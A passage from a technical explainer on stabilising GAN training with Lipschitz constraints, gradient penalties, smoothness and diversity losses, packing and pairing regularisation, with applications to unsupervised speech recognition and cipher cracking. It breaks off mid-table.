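$$W_1(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \Bigl[\underset{x\text{ real}}{\text{mean}}\, f(x) - \underset{x\text{ generated}}{\text{mean}}\, f(x)\Bigr]$$

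The critic here can return any real number, not just a probability. For the parallel lines with $\theta > 0$, the best critic is $f(x) = -x$. Its slope has size 1 everywhere, so the generator gets the same gradient whether the lines are 5 apart or 0.001 apart.

The Wasserstein distance also removes the barrier described in the section on mode collapse, which kept two generated points together. Suppose the real points are at 0 and 1 and both generated points are at 0, so the distance is 0.5. Moving one generated point by $s$ towards 1 reduces the distance to $(1-s)/2$, so the distance falls throughout the move. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. That requires the best critic among all 1-Lipschitz functions, but their algorithm only approximates it, using a network of limited size and five critic steps per generator step.

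### Four ways to limit the slope

Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping. After every update, the algorithm moves any critic weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 back to the nearer end. This takes almost no computation, but they call it "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". The range is hard to choose because its effect compounds across layers. With a limit of 0.01, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 5.12, so the largest possible slope over twelve such layers is about 300 million. With a limit of 0.001, the factor is at most 0.512 and the largest possible slope is about 0.0003.

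Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, observed this in 12-layer critics. At each clipping limit they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipped critics also learned overly simple functions that missed much of the structure of the data. They proposed a penalty instead, and the critic minimises

$$\underset{\tilde x\text{ generated}}{\text{mean}}\, f(\tilde x) - \underset{x\text{ real}}{\text{mean}}\, f(x) + \lambda\,\underset{\hat x}{\text{mean}}\,\bigl(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert - 1\bigr)^2$$

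The algorithm draws a real example $x$, a generated output $\tilde x$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then sets $\hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde x$. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* uses a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$ throughout. The target slope of 1 comes from a theorem that the optimal critic's gradient has length 1 along the straight lines between real and generated examples paired by the optimal transport plan. The algorithm pairs examples at random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the lines where the penalty applies.

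The penalty makes training much less sensitive to the choice of network. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each on small photographs, once with the standard loss and once with their penalised loss. The Inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, exceeded 5.0 for 189 architectures with the penalty and 42 with the standard loss. It exceeded 7.0 for 109 and 6 respectively. The researchers chose this set of architectures to show where the method succeeds, so these proportions don't apply to other networks. The runs with the penalty also used a different underlying loss and different training settings.

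The penalty requires extra computation, because the training algorithm has to differentiate a gradient (double backpropagation). It also rules out batch normalisation in the critic, because batch normalisation makes each example's score depend on the rest of the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the penalty also acts only at the sampled points, leaving much of the space unchecked.

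Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proposed two simpler penalties that need no points in between:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\underset{x\text{ real}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\underset{x\text{ generated}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the discriminator's raw score. These penalties pull the slope towards 0 instead of 1, and they also require double backpropagation.

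Miyato and colleagues' spectral normalisation limits the weights instead of measuring gradients. Let $\sigma(W)$ be the largest factor by which a weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. If the activation functions never stretch their inputs, which is true of ReLU, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of these factors. Replacing every $W$ with $W/\sigma(W)$ therefore keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, even in regions without samples. To estimate $\sigma(W)$, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose and rescales it, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. One round per update is enough in practice, so the method needs less computation than the interpolated penalty. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also describes a less strict method, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l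 \sigma(W_l)^2$ to the loss to discourage large factors without fixing their values.

The product can greatly overestimate the true slope. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a factor of 1, so the product is 1, but together the layers shrink both coordinates to a tenth. A spectrally normalised discriminator can therefore be much flatter than the condition requires.

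### A game with two numbers

The Dirac-GAN of Mescheder and colleagues shows why a target slope of 0 can work better than a target slope of 1. All real data are at the single point 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator's raw score is $\psi x$, so each player has one parameter. With high scores standing for real data, the original objective becomes

$$V = -\log 2 - \log\bigl(1 + e^{\psi\theta}\bigr)$$

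The solution is $\theta = \psi = 0$. If both players take very small gradient steps, their parameters follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = q\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -q\,\theta, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi\theta}}$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2\theta$ and the second by $2\psi$ and adding them gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(\theta^2 + \psi^2\bigr) = 2q\,\theta\psi - 2q\,\theta\psi = 0$$

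The pair $(\theta, \psi)$ therefore moves around a circle and never gets closer to the solution. If it starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, the discriminator first gives smaller numbers higher scores, and the generator moves left. When the generator reaches 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest, $\psi = -1$, which pushes the generator past the target. If both players update at once with step size $h$, each step multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2q^2$, so the pair spirals outwards. If they take turns, the pair keeps circling.

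In this game, $R_1$ and $R_2$ both equal $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's equation. Near the solution, $q$ is about 1/2, and the eigenvalues of the linearised system are

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}$$

The real parts of the eigenvalues give the rate of convergence, and any imaginary part produces circling. In the table, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

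| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | Spirals inwards, halving the distance about every 14 units of time |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Approaches without circling, at the fastest rate |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Approaches without circling, halving the distance about every 28 units of time |

Training converges with any positive penalty weight if the steps are small enough, but too strong a penalty can make it slower than a weak one would, because it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves.

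The interpolated penalty instead pulls the critic's slope towards 1 or −1, so when the generator reaches 0, the critic still has a slope and pushes it away again. Mescheder and colleagues found that training the Dirac-GAN with either this penalty or weight clipping doesn't converge if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per round. They acknowledge that the interpolated penalty has still worked well in practice. Hovering around a solution may do little harm if the steps are small.

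For general networks, they prove that training with $R_1$ or $R_2$ converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the steps are small enough. The generator must also be able to match the data exactly, and the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the data. Earlier theory had shown that, under suitable assumptions, training converges without a penalty when the data fill the space around them. It may not converge when the data lie on a thinner set, such as a line in a plane. Text is an extreme case, because encoded symbols are isolated points like the one in the Dirac-GAN.

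Their experiments fit this theory. On four two-dimensional datasets, $R_1$ and $R_2$ did slightly better than the interpolated penalty or no penalty. On larger image datasets, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with $R_1$ was stable.

### One-hot text and soft outputs

Text raises another problem because real and generated symbols usually have different formats. Each symbol in real text is one-hot, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that symbol's position. The generator outputs a probability for every symbol, since picking one would block the gradient. With two phonemes, a real /p/ is (1, 0), while a generator that correctly recognises a /p/ might output (0.9, 0.1).

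A discriminator can then separate real from generated text by checking whether the largest number is exactly 1. It would give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) the same score, so it would push the generator to be more confident without indicating which phoneme is right. *Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (Gomez, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls this uninformative discrimination, defined as giving clearly different scores to a one-hot symbol and a soft output that rounds to the same symbol.

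A Lipschitz condition limits how much a critic can reward the correct format. A 1-Lipschitz critic can reward (1, 0) over (0.9, 0.1) by at most 0.14, the distance between them, but it can reward (1, 0) over the wrong symbol, (0, 1), by up to 1.41. The protection is weaker for long sequences, because small differences in format add up. If all 100 positions of a transcript are soft by 0.1, its distance from the one-hot version is also 1.41, so the format can matter as much as one wrong symbol. Gulrajani and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why they could train a small text generator with their penalty. It produced 32 characters at a time and misspelled many words, but they couldn't get comparable text with the standard loss.

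Gomez and colleagues faced the same problem in cracking ciphers. Their system, CipherGAN, adapts CycleGAN to two unmatched collections, one of ordinary English text and one of enciphered text. It represents each real symbol by an embedding, a list of 256 trainable numbers, and each soft output by the average of all embeddings weighted by the generator's probabilities. The discriminator receives only these vectors. Training keeps adjusting the embeddings, so the points that stand for real symbols move slightly from step to step, and the discriminator can't concentrate its high scores on exact locations.

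The CipherGAN paper supports this with a theorem about a slightly different procedure, which replaces each real symbol with a random point from a small region around it. An optimal discriminator then gives nearby soft outputs roughly the same score as the symbol. The theorem assumes two generators that are exact inverses and roughly preserve volume near each symbol. CipherGAN uses embeddings that change during training instead of random points, so the support for its training method is mostly experimental. Embeddings made little difference on simple substitution ciphers but a large one on the Vigenère cipher, where the substitution changes with a symbol's position in the text.

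Even with embeddings, about three in four training runs failed until Gomez and colleagues added the interpolated penalty, with weight 10. They report good performance in every run after that and attribute the stability to the penalty. They had also switched to a squared-error loss, which they say improved stability substantially, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The table shows the share of symbols that the final system deciphered correctly.

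| Text | Distinct symbols | Simple substitution | Vigenère |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Characters | 58 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Words | 200 | 98.7% | 75.7% |

CipherGAN's training setup and the uneven symbol frequencies of English can explain why it found the right mapping. Both collections came from the same body of English text, so their symbol frequencies matched closely. The generators read one symbol at a time, with position information for the Vigenère cipher, and cycle consistency discouraged mapping two symbols to the same one. CipherGAN solved the most frequent symbols first and often confused punctuation marks with each other, as one would expect if the statistics determined the mapping.

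Another approach is to sharpen the generator's outputs. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested this on the TIMIT speech benchmark in *Learning Phone Recognition from Unpaired Audio and Phone Sequences*, with an interpolated penalty in every run. One version added random noise to the generator's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities (Gumbel-Softmax). Another also converted those probabilities to one-hot symbols and used an approximate gradient. The table gives phone error rates when the text didn't come from the training recordings.

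| Generator's output during training | Phone boundaries marked by people | Automatic boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft output | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 40.1% | 57.6% |
| Exact one-hot, approximate gradient | 52.2% | 67.6% |

Removing the format difference completely gave the worst results, probably because of the approximate gradient, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Modest sharpening seems better, at least with a penalty in place.

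### Sequences of different lengths

The interpolated penalty needs a real and a generated phoneme sequence of the same length, but their lengths rarely match. Liu and colleagues cut the longer sequence to match the shorter one before mixing them, as do Baevski and colleagues in wav2vec-U. If a real sentence has 40 phonemes and a generated transcript has 55, the penalty excludes the last 15 positions of the transcript. This probably does little harm with a convolutional discriminator, which applies the same weights at every position, but the penalty will rarely cover the end of the longer sequence. $R_1$ and $R_2$ don't have this problem, because they use each sequence separately.

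Wav2vec-U adds the interpolated penalty to the original logarithmic loss, not the Wasserstein loss. The theoretical reason for a slope of exactly 1 does not apply to the logarithmic loss, so the penalty is best understood as a practical way to control the discriminator.

The discriminator's design still matters when a penalty is used. Liu and colleagues compared three discriminators with the penalty, using human-marked boundaries and matched text. Their best convolutional discriminator gave a phone error rate of 31.5%, a deeper one with the same window of 17 positions gave 53.9%, and a transformer gave 78.0%. They explain that a strong discriminator may still separate real and generated sequences too easily when the generator is simple.

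### R3GAN

The relativistic paired loss from the section on mode collapse removes the barrier around collapsed solutions, but it doesn't make training converge. In the Dirac-GAN, it differs from the original objective only by a constant, so the two players circle in the same way. R3GAN, the image generator from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, therefore combines the paired loss with both $R_1$ and $R_2$. The paper proves that training with the paired loss and either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

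It tested each part on Stacked MNIST, the dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits. The last column shows a divergence between the generated frequencies and uniform frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations found | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |
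| Original | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |

In this experiment, the two penalties together made training stable, but almost a third of the combinations were still missing until the paired loss restored them.

The convergence theorem applies only near a solution, so the failure with $R_1$ alone doesn't contradict it. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, and the discriminator's score can be flat on real images but steep on generated ones. In the failed runs, the gradient on generated images exploded, and changing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent it. In the same paper, however, a stripped-down version of the older generator StyleGAN2 trained stably with $R_1$ alone. Recording the average gradient length separately on real and generated data is a practical precaution that requires no labels. In the stable runs, the two lengths were about equal even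 early in training.

R3GAN's full network also found all 1,000 combinations, while StyleGAN2 found 940. Their divergences were 0.029 and 0.42, respectively. On photographs of faces, the stripped-down StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet inception distance of 12.46. The new loss reduced it to 11.65, and modern network layers reduced it to 7.05, slightly better than the full StyleGAN2's 7.52. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network, although the paper argues that the stable loss made the network changes possible. After longer training, recall on faces was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet photographs, recall was 0.59, a little below the 0.63 typical of diffusion models. The paper did not test large text-to-image models.

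Other researchers soon adopted this recipe. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses it for a comparison model and lowers the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to images of embryos.

Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation the penalties require. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) replaces the exact gradient with a finite difference between an example's score before and after a small change. It also adds a small penalty that keeps scores centred, because the paired loss depends only on differences between scores and would otherwise let them all drift together. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes the exact penalties without double backpropagation, for a discriminator made of a frozen pretrained network with a small trainable part on top. It finds the gradient at the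 input, carries it forward through the frozen network, and measures how fast the trainable part's output changes in the resulting direction. That rate equals the squared length of the gradient, so one ordinary backward pass is then enough to update the trainable part.

### Why the penalty can't choose the mapping

All of these methods restrict the discriminator, which still receives only outputs. If a correct generator and a swapped one have the same output distribution, any given discriminator gives their outputs the same average score. Its average slope is also the same for both, whether measured on real examples, generated ones or random mixtures of the two. The loss with the penalty is therefore identical for both generators, whatever the penalty's form or weight. A penalty can change which solution a particular run reaches, but it does not favour the correct one.

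In *Completely Unsupervised Speech Recognition By A Generative Adversarial Network*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2019) trained a recogniser on TIMIT with an interpolated gradient penalty of weight 10. The phone error rate was 50.0% with a small generator that read 11 short frames of audio at a time. It rose to 71.6% with a recurrent generator, which can carry information across a whole recording. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recurrent generator was fooling the discriminator with output unrelated to the speech.

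Liu and colleagues, also using the penalty, later found a similar effect. A recurrent generator raised the error rate from 57.6% to 75.6% with automatic boundaries but made little difference with human-marked ones (41.9% against 40.1%). The two papers share authors and much of their set-up, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither reports a direct test of whether the recurrent generator ignored its input, and poor optimisation could also explain the high error rates. The shuffled-recording test from the previous section would help distinguish these explanations.

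## Adding smoothness and diversity terms

Gradient penalties restrict the discriminator, but a designer can also restrict the generator directly by adding terms to its loss. The speech recogniser wav2vec-U adds one term that penalises outputs that change too quickly and another that penalises using too few phonemes. These terms block some bad solutions, but they don't indicate which phoneme is correct.

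### The two terms in wav2vec-U

The generator gives each segment $t$ of a recording a list of probabilities $p_t$, one for each phoneme. The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \lVert p_t - p_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The penalty suits speech because the segments are shorter than phonemes. The wav2vec-U generator produces about 14 outputs per second, according to Liu and colleagues' wav2vec-U 2.0 paper, while the correct transcripts contain about 10 phonemes per second. Some neighbouring segments therefore belong to the same phoneme and should get the same label. The system merges neighbouring segments that share a label before passing the sequence to the discriminator. Without the penalty, the generator could more easily split one long vowel into two different phonemes.

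The diversity loss is the negative entropy of average phoneme use. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the generator gives to phoneme $k$ over a batch, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -H(\bar p) = \sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Baevski and colleagues say the average runs over a batch of recordings, but their formula can also be read as computing an entropy for each recording and then averaging the entropies. The difference matters if each recording comes out as one repeated phoneme that differs between recordings. The entropy over the whole batch would then be high, while the entropy for each recording would be zero.

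An example language with four symbols shows what the two terms block. Its text is 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. Suppose the correct transcript of a recording is ABACBADACB and each symbol covers two segments. Each change from one fully confident output to another adds 2 to the smoothness term, so the nine changes in the correct transcript add 18.

| Generator's output | Smoothness penalty (lower is better) | Entropy of average use, in bits (higher is better) |
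|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 18 | 1.85 |
| Correct transcript with A and D exchanged | 18 | 1.85 |
| Correct in the first segment of each symbol, next letter of the alphabet in the second (A after D) | 34 | 1.94 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| 25% for every symbol at every step | 0 | 2 |

The smoothness penalty alone would permit a constant output such as "always A", which the diversity loss blocks. The diversity loss alone would permit a flat distribution at every step (the last row). It would also slightly favour the unstable labels in the third row over the correct transcript, but the smoothness penalty blocks those labels.

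The flat distribution has the best possible value on both terms, so only the discriminator can rule it out. That should be easy, because real text consists of definite symbols. The merging step would also reduce the whole recording to a single output.

As a side effect, the smoothness penalty encourages blurred transitions between phonemes. Going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in one step adds 2 to the penalty, but passing through (0.5, 0.5) adds only 1. In wav2vec-U 2.0, Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to the raw scores before the system turns them into probabilities. Halving all the raw scores then cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing which phoneme scores highest, so this version also discourages confident outputs.

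### The pull towards uniform use

In the four-symbol language, an output with frequencies of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The true frequencies have an entropy of 1.85 bits, and uniform frequencies have 2 bits. The diversity loss therefore pushes the generator away from collapse, but it keeps pushing toward uniform frequencies after the generator has reached the true ones.

How far it pushes depends on its weight $\eta$. Suppose an ideal discriminator receives one symbol at a time. If $p_k$ is the true frequency of symbol $k$ and $q_k$ the generator's, the generator minimises

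$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) - \eta H(q)$$

Here the entropy is in nats. Setting the derivative to zero, with the frequencies constrained to sum to one, shows that $q_k^{1+\eta}/(p_k+q_k)$ must be the same for every symbol. Solving this numerically gives the best frequencies for each weight.

| Weight $\eta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 37.5% | 29.5% | 21.1% | 11.9% |
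| 1 | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.9% | 24.4% | 22.6% |

With a weight of 1, D appears almost twice as often as it should, and at least 13% of the outputs must be wrong. These weights don't apply to a real speech system. A discriminator that receives whole sequences limits this excess more strongly, because every extra D also disrupts the pairs and longer patterns around it. But the error is in the same direction, so a rare phoneme that appears too often is a reason to try a lower weight.

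Uniform use is a more sensible goal when the symbols have no true frequencies. The speech network wav2vec 2.0, which supplies the features for wav2vec-U, is trained with a similar entropy term that encourages it to use all the entries in two tables of 320 codes each. The network learns these codes during training, so they have no true frequencies for the term to distort.

Another option is a penalty that is lowest at the true distribution. Gong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, penalise differences between real and generated data in the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. They prove that, with this penalty added, the objective still reaches its minimum only when the two distributions are equal. Their method is for images. Applied to one-hot text, where the mean of a coordinate is the frequency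 of its symbol, the penalty would pull the frequency of A towards 40% instead of 25%. Matching the standard deviation would also block a flat output, whose coordinates never vary. However, the penalty requires text with the same symbol frequencies as the recordings.

### Exchanging symbols changes neither term

The first two rows of the transcript table have the same values on both terms, and this holds for any relabeling. Let $\pi$ reorder the symbols in the same way at every step. Then

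$$\lVert \pi p_t - \pi p_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert p_t - p_{t+1}\rVert^2, \qquad H(\pi \bar p) = H(\bar p)$$

Both expressions are sums over the symbols, so relabeling the symbols only changes the order of the numbers being added. Baevski and colleagues use a set of 39 English phonemes, so every mapping belongs to a group of about $2 \times 10^{46}$ relabelings for which each term has the same value.

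Only the discriminator can favour the correct labels, and only if the statistics it receives differ between correct and incorrect labels. In the four-symbol language, single-symbol frequencies are enough, because exchanging A and D would make D the most common symbol instead of A.

The two terms can still affect which labels a training run reaches. A generator that stops using D gives the discriminator no examples of D in the wrong places, so it gets little information about where D belongs. The terms could plausibly reduce errors by keeping every symbol in use, which gives the discriminator examples of each to judge.

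### What ablations have measured

Baevski and colleagues call the smoothness penalty "useful" and the diversity loss "helpful", but they don't report the effect of removing either one. Their published ablations vary the amount of data, the preprocessing and the phoneme set. In wav2vec-U 2.0, the diversity weight could be 0 or 3, so some models may have had no diversity loss. The step-by-step comparison between the two systems doesn't vary either term.

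A close relative of the smoothness penalty does have an isolated measurement. Chen and colleagues train a generator that labels every short frame of audio, while a separate program groups the frames into segments. Their within-segment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i,j\,\in\,\text{same segment}} (y_i - y_j)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of recordings in a batch and $y_i$ is the list of phoneme probabilities for frame $i$. In practice, they compare six random pairs of frames per segment. Unlike the smoothness penalty, this loss costs a correct transcript nothing if the boundaries are right, because it never compares frames across a boundary. If the program misses a boundary, however, the loss pushes two different phonemes towards the same label.

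On the TIMIT benchmark, removing this loss raised the phone error rate from 51.9% to 62.6%. Removing the random deletions and duplications applied to the text raised it only from 50.0% to 51.9%. Both measurements used automatic boundaries and text that didn't come from the training recordings.

The large effect makes sense because the discriminator receives only one randomly chosen frame from each segment during training. The within-segment loss passes the resulting correction on to the other frames, whose outputs could otherwise differ. The result is strong evidence that the loss helps in this system, although Chen and colleagues report single error rates without the variation between seeds. It is weaker evidence that the penalty helps in wav2vec-U, whose generator receives features already averaged over each segment.

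### Giving the discriminator several outputs at once

Researchers can't list the symbols in a picture and compute their entropy, so they have found other ways to reward variety. One is to let the discriminator compare outputs. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) points out that when the discriminator scores examples separately, similar outputs get similar gradients, so they all move towards whichever point currently scores highest.

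Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator a measure of how close each example is to the rest of its batch. A layer of the discriminator turns example $x_i$ into features, and a trainable tensor turns those into several short vectors $M_{i,b}$. For each $b$, the discriminator then computes

$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\bigl(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b}\rVert_1\bigr)$$

and passes the result to its next layer along with the ordinary features. In a batch of 64 identical pictures, every term in the sum is 1 and the total is 64. If every pair of pictures is a distance of 3 apart, the total is about 4. Real batches also have some typical value, so a generator can't gain by making its outputs as different as possible. It has to match the closeness of real examples.

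Removing these features sharply lowered the Inception score on CIFAR-10, more than removing the class labels did. But Salimans and colleagues also wanted to train classifiers from a few labelled images, and minibatch discrimination worked less well for this than another of their techniques. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a simpler version, used in the image generator Progressive GAN, that computes the standard deviation of each feature across the batch and averages the results.

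*PacGAN* (2017) proposes a smaller change, which only requires enlarging the discriminator's first layer. The discriminator receives a pack of $m$ examples joined into one input, either all real or all generated, and gives the pack a single score.

Two imperfect generators illustrate the argument for packing. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first generator covers only the range from 0.2 to 1, so it misses a fifth of the data. The second covers the whole range but puts 30% of its outputs in the lower half and 70% in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real data, so a discriminator trained to estimate this distance from single examples would penalise them equally.

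For packs of $m$ examples, the distance for the first generator is $1 - 0.8^m$, because a real pack can be distinguished from a generated one whenever at least one of its examples falls below 0.2. For the second generator, only the number of examples in the upper half matters, so the distance is that between two binomial distributions.

| Examples per pack | Generator that misses a fifth of the data | Generator with uneven proportions |
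|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Packing therefore penalizes a generator more for missing part of the data than for producing it in uneven proportions. The paper proves a general version of this for an ideal discriminator and a simplified loss.

The experiments on Stacked MNIST, with its 1,000 digit combinations, support the argument. The table shows the average number of combinations found.

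| Set-up | Standard discriminator | Minibatch discrimination | Packs of 2 | Packs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 78.9 | 24.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 78.5 | 264.1 | 484.5 | 667.4 |
| Discriminator half the generator's size | 487.7 | 837.1 | 840.7 | 820.2 |

Larger packs don't always help, as the last row shows. Minibatch discrimination was unstable in the main experiment, where it increased the discriminator's parameter count from 4.3 million to 48 million. Extra parameters probably don't explain the benefit of packing, because on a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, changing the discriminator's size had little effect on the number of clusters found, while packing clearly increased it.

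Packing also helped when the discriminator already had a gradient penalty. With smaller networks and a Wasserstein loss, the number of combinations rose from 314 to 928 with packs of two and to 966 with packs of four.

Packing suits generators that turn random noise into independent outputs, especially when the designer doesn't want to tune another loss weight. Real and generated packs must be drawn the same way. If a generated pack held four transcripts from one audiobook and a real pack held four unrelated sentences, the discriminator could tell them apart by topic. Like a gradient penalty, packing can't distinguish the correct mapping from a swapped one with the same output distribution.

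A statistical test can also compare a whole batch with the real data. *Testing Generated Distributions in GANs to Penalize Mode Collapse* (Gong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to the generator's loss. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a generated batch and the real data. On Stacked MNIST, the penalty raised the number of digit combinations generated from 24 to 1,000. The penalty tests each pixel separately and averages the results, so it can't directly detect unrealistic combinations of pixels.

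They also gave trained discriminators batches of 128 real images that all showed the same digit combination. The standard discriminator scored these 0.776 on average, which they interpret as a failure to reject batches without variety. But every image was real, so a discriminator that scores images separately should score them highly. The test makes sense only if the discriminator mixes information across the batch, as batch normalisation does.

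### Rewarding different outputs for the same input

Some tasks have many good outputs for one input. For example, a drawing of a building's front could become a photograph of a brick house or a white one. Designers usually give the generator random noise $z$ along with the drawing $c$, but the output often doesn't depend on the noise, so the generator produces only one photograph per drawing.

Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, reward the generator for using the noise. Their mode-seeking term asks it to maximise

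$$\frac{d\bigl(G(c,z_1),\,G(c,z_2)\bigr)}{d(z_1,z_2)}$$

where $d$ is the sum of absolute differences. If two noise vectors give the same picture, the ratio is zero. On a dataset of building fronts with known pairs, the term raised the average perceptual distance between outputs for the same drawing from 0.0003 to 0.189. The Fréchet inception distance fell from 139 to 93, so the pictures also became more like real ones as a group. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the input was only a class label. There the Fréchet distance fell from 29.7 to 28.7, and the match with the real distribution became slightly worse for birds and deer.

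The ratio does not distinguish realistic variety from unrealistic variety. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) use nearly the same term in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* but cap the ratio, except when the generator's outputs are already bounded. They also varied the term's weight in experiments on images of building fronts.

| Weight | Perceptual distance between outputs | Fréchet inception distance |
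|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 191 |

Raising the weight from 8 to 20 added little variety and made the pictures much less realistic. The best weight may also differ between inputs, since some have more valid outputs than others. *Selectively increasing the diversity of GAN-generated samples* (2022) therefore multiplies the term by the variance of the real examples for each input. That requires real examples grouped by input, which unpaired data don't provide.

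Mode-seeking terms suit tasks with several valid outputs per input, such as colouring a picture or filling in its missing parts, but not speech recognition, where a recording usually has one correct transcript. Applying the terms to pairs of recordings would cause a similar problem, because two people saying the same sentence produce very different audio but their transcripts should be identical.

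### Collapse within a mode

*PacGAN* distinguishes two problems that are both called mode collapse, either of which can happen without the other. A generator may miss kinds of output that exist in the real data, or it may map distant noise vectors to nearly the same output.

Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, address the second problem. They train an extra network to work out which noise vector produced each picture in a batch of $B$. It gives picture $i$ and noise vector $j$ a similarity $s_{ij}$, and the loss is

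$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The generator and the extra network both minimise this loss. If all 64 pictures in a batch are identical, the network can only guess, and the loss can't fall below $\log 64 \approx 4.16$. If the pictures form 32 identical pairs, the lowest possible loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It can approach zero only if every picture is distinguishable. In principle, differences too small for a person to notice could be enough, so a low pairing loss doesn't prove that the pictures are visibly varied.

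Lin and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of real examples with a generated example nearby. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, they compared the pairing loss with the gradient penalty $R_1$.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.992 | 0.184 | 0.083 |
| $R_1$ | 0.967 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| Pairing loss | 0.974 | 0.494 | 0.483 |
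| Both | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.861 |

The gradient penalty helped the generator reach every cluster, but the outputs stayed bunched within each one. The pairing loss spread them out but left one cluster poorly covered. The combination did much better because each term addressed the problem the other left. On data spread evenly around a ring, which has no separate clusters to miss, the pairing loss alone raised coverage from 0.336 to 0.851, and adding $R_1$ didn't improve it further. R3GAN, from the section on gradient penalties, still produced bunched outputs on these toy datasets.

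On CIFAR-10, the size of the benefit depended on data augmentation, which randomly alters the images given to the discriminator. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Recall, no augmentation | Coverage, no augmentation | Recall, with augmentation | Coverage, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
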